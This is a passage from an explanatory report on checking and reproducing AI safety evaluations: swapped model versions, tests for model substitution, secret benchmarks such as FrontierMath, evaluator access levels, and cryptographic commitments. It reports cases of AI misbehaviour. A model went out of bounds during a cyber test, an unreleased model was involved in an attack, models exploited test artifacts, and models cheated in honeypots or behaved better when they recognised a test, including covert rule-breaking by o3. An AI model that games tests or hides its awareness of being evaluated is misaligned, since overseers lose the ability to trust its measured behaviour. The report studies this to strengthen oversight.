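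Small differences in the instructions also changed the results. In the system card's account of the same test, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither rate matches AISI's headline figure of 29.2%, so anyone comparing them needs to know which runs and instructions each figure covers.

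A single report may even contain scores from several versions of a model. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint of Astra, a "helpful-only" checkpoint without the usual biological restrictions, and two configurations with safeguards. Astra's 57.8% on VCT, a biology test, came from the ordinary pre-release checkpoint, but its 83% on a task about rebuilding published biological AI models came from the helpful-only one, so the two scores don't describe the same model.

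The VCT score also excludes questions that the model refused to answer, which can change a result considerably. On OpenAI's own test of laboratory troubleshooting, Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If OpenAI adjusted the score by excluding refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of the questions. A version with the same knowledge and fewer refusals could therefore score up to 15 points higher.

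Developers also update models after release. OpenAI warns in the system card that the scores it gives for older models may come from later versions and may differ from those it published at launch. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview changed within about a month of its launch. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer checkpoint in May 2026, and that it completed a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed the attack before. Someone who knew only the product name might have thought that this result conflicted with AISI's earlier one.

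Some models never become available. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in the July attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Outsiders can study the records of what it did, but they can't run it unless OpenAI kept the weights and lets them.

Government cyber tests now routinely use configurations that the public cannot buy. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that this was true of the versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that AISI tested in July. In December, AISI published a test of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled. OpenAI responded that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter cyber safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

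A company that serves a model may also change it to save money. It may quantize the model, storing each weight with fewer bits, which reduces memory use but may slightly change the answers. Less honestly, it may advertise one model and secretly run a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and points out that it undermines both reproducible research and benchmarks run through such services.

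### Detecting a changed model from its answers

A tester with only black-box access can't inspect the weights, and a single answer reveals little because a model's answers vary anyway. But a changed model will usually give some answers more often and others less often. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such shifts. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses some prompts. In the main experiments, there were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and the model had to continue each one.
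2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted reference, such as downloaded weights, and the same number from the service under suspicion, the endpoint.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. This is the pair's similarity.
4. The tester calculates the distance between the two sets of answers:

Distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

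5. The tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference.

For example, suppose a prompt asks for a colour in one word, and the reference model answers "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%. Two of its answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the endpoint answers "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%, two of its answers match with probability 0.82, and one answer from each model matches with probability 0.58. The distance is 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If the endpoint also answered "red" 60% of the time, the distance would be zero, apart from sampling error.

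Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, which is the chance that it detects a real change:

| Change | Chance of detection with about 250 answers from each side |
|---|---|
| Quantization or watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the text) | 77.4% in the median case |
| Storing the weights in 16 bits rather than 32 | Much lower |
| Further training of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples | Over 50% after one pass through the data |
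| Replacement with a different model | 100%, except within the Llama family |
| Replacement of one Llama model with a close relative | About 75% |

The test misses many small changes at this sample size, so a pass is weak evidence that nothing has changed. It is much better at detecting a completely different model. Collecting more answers raises the chance of detection and costs little.

The researchers then ran the test on 31 real endpoints through which nine companies sold access to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They used a stricter 1% limit on false alarms and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven endpoints failed, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers.

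One endpoint, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Its answers varied less than the reference answers, which could be due to a different sampling setting, so the result does not prove that Perplexity had replaced the model. The test can't determine why answers differ or whether the endpoint is worse. On a coding task, differences in accuracy were only moderately related to the distance.

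One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which is one of the nine companies. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company and says that no provider saw the results before publication. Readers can also check the result themselves, because the researchers published their code and a million model answers.

The test has more serious limits for frontier models. Anyone can get a reference for Llama by running Meta's weights, but only OpenAI can produce one for Astra. An outsider can compare this month's answers with last month's and notice a change, but can't tell whether either version is the one AISI tested.

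A dishonest provider could also evade the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers providers that substitute the model for only a random share of requests, and providers that recognise a benchmark and treat it differently. Random substitution works because the distance shrinks with the square of the share of substituted requests. If only a tenth of requests went to the changed model in the colour example, the endpoint would answer "red" 63% of the time. The distance would fall from 0.18 to 0.0018, and the tester would need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it.

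Later studies have applied such tests to resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It combined Gao and colleagues' test with fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's responses with the typical responses of known models. One reseller's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from the official models' answers. The paper cautions that passing the test does not prove that a service supplies the model it claims to, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

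*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses partial substitution. Its method checks whether a service is honest and estimates what share of requests goes to another model, but it needs reference answers from the genuine model. The tests cover 16 models from ten families, including swaps between models of the same family.

### Snapshots, archives and saved answers

A dated snapshot is a model version that a developer offers under a fixed name and promises not to change. It lets a second team request the version the first team used, rather than whatever the product name now refers to. A team can check the promise by saving some answers and comparing them with later ones. But a snapshot of the public model would not have helped anyone obtain AISI's version of Astra. Developers can also change the safeguards around a snapshot, and they eventually retire most snapshots.

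Archived checkpoints would be more useful for disputed safety results. If a developer kept the exact weights of every version that evaluators tested, including versions without safeguards, an approved team could rerun the test years later. The archive would also need to include the classifiers, system prompts and serving software, since all of these can affect a score.

The main objection to archives is security, because thieves would most want a capable model without safeguards. OpenAI already encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them. An archive with similar protection seems feasible, although the developer would still decide who could use it.

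Evaluators could run a simpler check themselves. While testing an unreleased model, they could save its answers to a few hundred harmless prompts, such as unfinished Wikipedia paragraphs, and compare them with the public model's answers after release. Cyber classifiers should not affect these answers, so a clear difference would suggest that the developer had changed the model itself or its settings. Gao and colleagues found that even training on computer code shifted a model's Wikipedia continuations enough to detect. The comparison would help readers judge whether the evaluation still applies to the public model, although they still would not have access to the tested version.

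### Publishing the questions or keeping them secret

Outsiders can find and fix errors in a public test, as they could with the faulty pyreverse task in SWE-bench Verified. While testing Astra, OpenAI also found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, could not reliably identify the cause of a vulnerability. OpenAI improved the grader and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

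Publication also makes contamination more likely. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, then used a different published one from memory. OpenAI believes contamination may have inflated the score.

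ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department, argues for openness by default but lists material that evaluators should withhold. This includes hazardous questions, methods for getting around safeguards, and enough of the test questions to limit contamination. Evaluators have several ways to do this, and each gives up some outside checking:

| Approach | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
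|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | All questions, answers and grading | Later models may train on the answers, and some answers may be dangerous |
| Publish part and hold out the rest | The published part | Errors in the held-out part can go unnoticed |
| Replace the questions regularly | Old questions, if the evaluator publishes them | New sets are costly, and their scores are hard to compare with earlier ones |
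| Share the questions with a second evaluator | The second evaluator's report | Readers have to trust both evaluators |
| Publish only a description and invented examples | The general design | Readers can't check the actual questions or answers |

Evaluators can compare a model's scores on the published and withheld parts of a split test. If the parts are equally difficult and the model does much better on the published one, it has probably seen the questions or something similar. Evaluators can also put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, in the published files to help detect whether they have entered training data. ISED considers such methods insufficient because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. It recommends withholding a large proportion of the test but doesn't specify the exact amount.

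Replacement questions avoid contamination for a while. OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memorization can't explain all of its advantage. But the new version is internal, so outsiders can't check it.

New tests can also become outdated quickly. For its December report, AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. TRT Haber reports that AISI had planned to use it for several months, but that OpenAI's models beat it the first time AISI tested them.

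Only insiders can find some of the faults in secret tests. In one of OpenAI's unpublished biology tests, the model had to choose which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The model was not supposed to know that only one would, but some checkpoints inferred it from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading the transcripts and retired the test partly for this reason.

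Evaluators can disclose such faults without publishing the test. AISI did so with Zero Energy, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A misconfigured router had let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well in the simulation. Readers can tell from these details that the test was easier than AISI intended. If a second team rebuilt the network and corrected the router, its test would be harder, so a lower success rate would not refute the first result.

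ISED recommends that evaluators explain how they created and validated hazardous questions, and provide summary information and perhaps invented examples. It distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies and the developer should receive. For instance, a government institute might see the method that defeated a model's safeguards, while the public would learn only the general set-up. OpenAI similarly showed its detailed scenarios for biological attacks to selected third parties but did not publish them.

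Sharing a hazardous test with a second evaluator comes closest to replicating it, because that evaluator can look for wrong answers, rerun the test and publish its own conclusion. The British and American institutes have some experience of this. AISI lists their joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. A second evaluator adds less if it relies on the same developer for access or accepts the first team's answer key without checking it.

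### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that secrecy can protect a benchmark but also hide information about it. It consists of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate level to research level (Tier 4). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and that the hardest take days. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers from the internet.

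OpenAI did have access to FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* now states that OpenAI supports the project, but Epoch did not mention this when it introduced the benchmark in November 2024. Epoch acknowledged the support that December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for Epoch had not known that OpenAI was involved.

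Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, responded to the criticism on the online forum LessWrong in January 2025. He wrote that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. He said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch was keeping a held-out set to check results independently. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them.

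The reply was candid about the failure to disclose, but outsiders still had to rely on an unwritten promise, and that promise covered only training. A developer that knows the answers can compare several checkpoints or prompts on the benchmark and keep whichever scores best, which can inflate the result without training on the problems. This does not show that OpenAI did so.

A held-out set of 50 problems can reveal a large unfair advantage but might miss a moderate one. Suppose a model solves 70% of the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has and 60% of the 50 held-out problems. The standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so the 95% interval around the ten-point gap runs from roughly −5 to +25, and chance could easily explain the gap. The held-out problems also pass through the developer's servers whenever Epoch tests a closed model, so their secrecy depends partly on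 how the developer handles the data.

Secrecy also kept most mathematicians from checking the problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. It believed most of the flags were correct and promised new scores after a thorough human review. On 12 June, it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

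systems-analysis.ru gives the numbers behind that percentage. The original benchmark had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch corrected 123 of the former and 12 of the latter, and removed another five and seven. That makes 147 of 350 problems, and leaves 338. The error rate was similar in both parts, at about 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in Tier 4.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from the digital agency Digital Applied, reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version and that the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The old scores were therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics each could do. The corrections changed both the problems and how Epoch checks answers, so a team that wants to reproduce a 2025 score needs the original version with its errors.

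Publishing the problems might have exposed the errors sooner, since Epoch completed Tiers 1–3 more than 15 months before the correction. But publication doesn't guarantee early detection. SWE-bench Verified was public, and OpenAI's audit still came well over a year after its release. Epoch deserves some credit for looking for errors in its own benchmark and announcing the problem before it had corrected scores to offer. But outsiders can't confirm the 42% or judge whether errors remain, because the problems are still secret.

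Epoch AI has since found a way to test mathematical ability without secret questions. Its FrontierMath Erdős evaluations use public problems that nobody had solved, so models had no solutions to memorise. People or AI systems had solved 17 of them by the end of October 2026, but Epoch AI says that every model it had evaluated had a knowledge cutoff before the first of these solutions. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of 72 hours and $300.

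Epoch links to the full transcript and a Lean proof for some of the solutions from its own attempts. Lean is a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, so a sceptic can run the check without trusting Epoch or the model's developer. But a problem is no longer a clean test for later models once someone publishes a solution, and we learn little from a model's failure if no one can solve the problem. The method also would not work for questions about biological weapons, because a correct answer may be too dangerous to publish.

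## What evaluators are allowed to examine

The developer decides how closely an evaluator may examine a model, what the evaluator may read about it and how long the work can take. These limits determine which conclusions a test can support. Because of them, an evaluator with the right version of the model and a sound set of questions can still miss a dangerous ability.

### Three kinds of access

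*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it, because a developer can provide one freely while limiting another.

Evaluators' access to a model ranges from sending it prompts to reading and changing its internal computations. Developers can also give evaluators information about the training data, the product's settings, the safeguards and the results of internal tests. This information can be as little as a yes-or-no statement, as when OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

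Evaluators often have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Some evaluators now get longer. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.

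Ample access of one kind does not always make up for limited access of another. An evaluator with only a week probably can't use a thousand pages of internal documents, and some hidden behaviours can be detected in a model's internal computations but not from documentation, however extensive.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three kinds into access levels (AL). In the table, activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, and gradients measure how its output would change if its weights or inputs changed slightly.

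| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs before release, including versions without safeguards and the raw reasoning text | Topics in the training data, system prompt, description of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Find obvious weaknesses and give basic assurance |
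| AL2, grey-box | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, control over sampling, and the probabilities of output tokens | Also the settings used to run the model and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Design targeted tests, draw out hidden abilities, put more pressure on safeguards |
| AL3, white-box | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients and full access to the safety classifiers | Also the make-up of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Study internal mechanisms and check the developer's reported results |

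By this standard, the one-week evaluations of the Claude models fell short of even AL1. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. In January 2026, they found no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model. That may be changing. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI announced in November that the interpretability company Goodfire would analyse its models' internals.

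The labels are not yet used consistently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, adopts the same three levels but places raw reasoning text and system prompts at AL2. A reader who sees "AL1" in an evaluation report therefore can't tell whether the evaluator read the model's reasoning. A list of what the evaluator could see and do would be more useful.

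### From ordinary outputs to the model's internals

An evaluator who sees only a model's ordinary outputs can prove that it does something harmful, for example with a single transcript in which it writes working malware. But the evaluator can't conclude from refusals that the model is unable to write malware, because a safeguard may have stopped it. Limits on the number of requests can also leave too few results for useful statistics.

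Testing a model with its safeguards disabled, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, shows what the model can do when nothing blocks it, although a failure might still result from the evaluator's prompts. It doesn't show how well the safeguards protect the public, so the most useful arrangement lets the evaluator switch them on and off and compare the results.

The raw reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what a model writes while working towards an answer. Customers often see only a summary of it. If a model fails to exploit a vulnerability, the raw text may show that it misunderstood the software, or that it knew the next step and chose not to take it. But a model can act on something it never writes down, so innocent-looking reasoning does not prove that the model had no hidden aim.

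Fine-tuning lets evaluators find out what a model could do if someone with bad intentions trained it further. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way. If the fine-tuned model succeeds at a task, such a person could reach the same level with similar data and effort, but this does not show that the original model already had the ability, since the fine-tuning may have taught it.

Token probabilities, which are also part of AL2, help evaluators detect rare behaviour. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous request once in 2,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has only about a 39% chance of seeing a "yes", while one who can read its probability directly needs a single run.

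An evaluator with access to a model's activations and weights can look for an internal pattern that accompanies deception, suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. If it does, this is good evidence that something connected with the pattern affects behaviour in that test. Finding no such pattern is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the model may represent deception in a way the evaluator's tools don't detect.

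### When an evaluator finds nothing

Suppose that, before any testing, readers think there is a 30% chance that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Two teams test the model, and neither finds this ability. The first team has a week and access only to ordinary outputs, which gives it a 40% chance of finding the ability if it exists. The second has two months, a version without safeguards and permission to fine-tune, which gives it a 90% chance.

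After the first team's report, the chance that the model has the ability is still about 20%:

(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 0.20

After the second team's report it is about 4%. Both teams could truthfully write that they found no evidence of the ability, and a reader who saw only that sentence would not know how much reassurance to take from it. A positive result doesn't have this problem if false alarms are impossible, because a discovery made in a week is then as strong evidence as one made in two months.

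These percentages are invented, and real evaluators rarely know how often their methods would find an ability that a model has. They could estimate this by training a model to hide a harmless skill, then giving the model to a team that doesn't know what to look for.

Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that it might have recognised them as tests.

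### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. One way to study its effects is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, and added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

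The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. It covers a single environment and deliberately uses the line that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments. It also measures how the model reacts to information about a test, not whether it would notice one unaided. Even so, anyone with access to the two models can repeat it.

In a November 2026 OpenAI study, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how models behaved in a safety test called "Respecting warnings" with how they behaved in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

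The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought the test measured resistance to malicious planted instructions, presumably because they took the genuine warnings for a trap. The researchers caution that the match between test and real cases is approximate. The two groups of attempts may also have differed in other ways. But the result contradicts the common assumption that awareness of a test always makes a model look safer than it is.

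OpenAI also says that models get better at spotting tests with each generation, for example by noticing inconsistent answers from simulated tools. A test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to its successor, so running the same test on both does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American ones.

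Measurements of evaluation awareness are hard to compare. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is in a test may give it the idea. Another approach is to show a model transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and see whether it can tell them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), from the research group LASR Labs, found that the choice of model used to write the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in results and could change which models ranked as most aware. A question that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another.

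### Apollo Research's case for looking inside

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that black-box tests are no longer enough for assessing deception. A deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. Evaluators can catch this if the model mentions the test in its reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to look for signs of recognition in the model's activations, and to suppress those signs and see how the model then behaves.

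Apollo's behavioural evidence comes from joint work with OpenAI on its o3 model. When the researchers removed passages about being tested from o3's reasoning and let it continue, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model stated. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

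Apollo asks that evaluators have access to at least a model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer's own staff can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. Outsiders should also have whatever access the developer relied on for its own evaluation, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from this access, but its argument can be checked against the work of others.

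The o3 experiment supports a more modest demand than the title suggests, because it required permission to edit the model's reasoning text, which ordinary customers don't have, but not access to activations. The effect also may not hold for every model. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, a draft report by Jonnalagadda (2026), cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which similar edits had little effect on models with downloadable weights.

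A better argument for internal access is that a model's behaviour can depend on its awareness of being tested even when its reasoning never mentions a test, so an evaluator who reads only the reasoning can miss the effect. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used type hints more often in tests, by 7.0 percentage points, and a smaller model did so by 65.3 points.

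Internal methods can do better, at least in the laboratory. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to use type hints in tests, then steered it by adding a chosen set of numbers to its activations to strengthen or weaken a pattern. The steered model behaved in tests as it would in ordinary use. The researchers had derived the numbers from the model before this training, so they did not need to know in advance how its behaviour would change. Nguyen, in *Probing and steering evaluation awareness*, reports that steering also recovered some of the knowledge a model had withheld on a test of hazardous topics.

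These experiments used models whose hidden behaviour the researchers already knew, so they could check their findings against it. Nobody can do this for a frontier model. If a probe (a simple statistical classifier applied to a model's activations) flags silent awareness in 6.5% of cases, some of those may be false alarms, and the probe may have missed others.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured how well probes trained on six downloadable models from four families separated test prompts from ordinary ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random test prompt than to a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best probe for each model scored above 0.7. At exactly 0.7, a probe would still rank three pairs in ten the wrong way round. A probe may also respond to something that merely tends to accompany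 tests, such as tidy formatting.

Steering has a similar weakness. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, in which suppressing one awareness pattern moderately increased misbehaviour, while suppressing other supposed awareness patterns had much smaller effects. An evaluator who had suppressed only one of those other patterns might have concluded that awareness hardly mattered. Steering can also disturb a model in unrelated ways, so Anthropic compared the results with those of random changes.

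Some remedies for evaluation awareness don't need internal access. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in several downloadable models depended on whether the task was plausible, and disappeared when the researchers removed system prompt instructions about the model's own thinking. Anthropic has built tests from real internal transcripts. But according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company doesn't think greater realism is enough and thinks its models may recognise tests more often than it can measure.

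Apollo is right that evaluators need white-box access for one important purpose, checking whether a model that behaved well had recognised the test without saying so. It has not shown that white-box results are reliable enough to settle this. Its demand for equal access is its strongest argument, because outsiders can't verify a safety claim based on steering if only the developer can steer the model.

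### Why developers limit access

Developers worry first about theft. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, which soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The risk of a leak is a good reason not to hand out copies of a frontier model, but a weaker reason to refuse all white-box access, because evaluators can study activations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The interface would still need limits, since someone who collected enough internal data might be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

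Even limited access to a model can expose trade secrets. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Details of the training data would help competitors, and an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

Access to customer data is a particular problem for research on evaluation awareness. To repeat OpenAI's comparison of tests and real use, an outsider would need records of what Codex customers did, and even anonymised records may contain private code or business information.

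Giving evaluators access mostly takes staff time, because employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work. A long evaluation may also delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each developer appoint one person to coordinate with evaluators, and argue that practices from other industries can handle most of these risks.

RUSI's paper examines the security risks in more detail. It draws on 39 experts and three workshops in late 2025, and had support from Google, which has an interest in the outcome. Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. Three of their rows show the pattern:

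| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting around safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High |

Even ordinary prompting carries some risk of theft, because a competitor can train a copy on a model's answers. OpenAI has said that DeepSeek may have done this. Hurel and colleagues based their ratings on expert judgement and describe them as indicative. Most of their real-world examples did not involve evaluators, and there is little public evidence of how often evaluators cause leaks.

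The paper's proposals mostly adapt ordinary security practice. Evaluators would get only the access their test requires, through accounts that expire automatically and require hardware security keys. Developers would log the evaluators' sessions and keep sensitive material in environments that prevent anyone from exporting it, perhaps using secure hardware. Contracts would require both sides to report breaches, and would require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a set number of hours. In return, evaluators who act in good faith would have legal protection.

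Hurel and colleagues also want developers and evaluators to agree on common terms for access, work more closely with cybersecurity specialists, and revise the risk ratings as evidence from real evaluations comes in. Revising the ratings is important because a developer can currently refuse access by citing a theoretical risk, and nobody can say how likely that risk is. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, for example, allows OpenAI to withhold information on grounds of security, trade secrets or technical infeasibility.

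### Stronger findings that fewer people can repeat

The one-line experiment on Fable 5.2 shows that the model's behaviour changed when it read about a test, but not why. Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview went further by looking inside the model for recognition that it was being tested, and suppressing that recognition. A sceptic can rerun the first experiment on the public model, but rerunning the second requires access that only Anthropic can grant.

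Evaluators can reduce this loss by publishing their code and showing that the method works on a downloadable model, so that others can at least test the method. They can also report a simpler black-box version of the experiment alongside the white-box one, which lets outsiders check part of the finding. To check the rest, a developer could give a second team the same access to the same checkpoint, along with the first team's probes and steering settings. The second team should also build its own probes, because reusing the originals would reproduce any mistake in them.

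The original agreement would have to provide for such arrangements, including an archived copy of the checkpoint. Goodfire's work at OpenAI will be an early test. Goodfire has some of the deepest access any outsider has had to a closed model. It plans to publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

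## Verifying a result while the model and test stay secret

Readers can still check some facts about a test when a second team can't get the model or the questions. Using cryptography, an evaluator can prove that it did not change the questions after seeing the results, and a developer can prove which weights produced a score, without either publishing anything secret. The developer wants to protect its weights, and the evaluator wants to stop the developer from training on the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements for outside testing do especially little to protect the evaluator's secrets.

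### Committing to a test in advance

The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" gives a string that begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence gives a string that begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work backwards from a hash to an unknown file.

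Suppose an evaluator has five multiple-choice questions and a rule that a model needs four correct answers to pass. The evaluator puts the questions, the answer key and the rule in one file, adds a long random string, and publishes the file's hash. It then runs the test, and the model gets three answers right. The evaluator gives the file to a checker both sides have agreed on, who recomputes the hash. If the evaluator had since lowered the pass mark to three, the hashes would not match.

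The random string prevents the developer from guessing the answer key. Five questions with four options each have only 1,024 possible keys, so if the file contained only the key, the developer could hash all of them instantly and see which one matched.

This kind of hash commitment rules out changing the questions, answers or scoring rule after the fact. It would be a good way to pre-register a secret test, including its rule on cheating. But the evaluator could commit to ten versions of the file and later reveal the most convenient one, so it should publish a single commitment publicly. The checker also needs the transcripts to confirm that the evaluator asked the questions in the file. A hash can't prove that the questions are any good or that the developer had never seen them.

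Developers can commit to a model's weights in the same way. The hash would identify the exact version that an evaluator tested, but would not by itself prove that those weights produced the score.

### Running a test inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. As RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains, it encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. The chip can also produce a remote attestation, a signed statement about which software and data it ran. An evaluation in an enclave works roughly like this:

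1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights. The evaluator publishes hashes of the questions and the scoring code.
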